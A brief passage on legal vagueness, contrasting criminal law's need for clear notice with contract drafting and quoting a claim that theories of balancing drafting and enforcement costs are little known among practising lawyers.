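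Vagueness is much harder to justify in a criminal law, because people need to know what is illegal before they act. A vague contract also doesn't show that its drafters chose vagueness strategically. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, writes that the theory of balancing drafting costs against enforcement costs is "virtually unknown among practicing lawyers".
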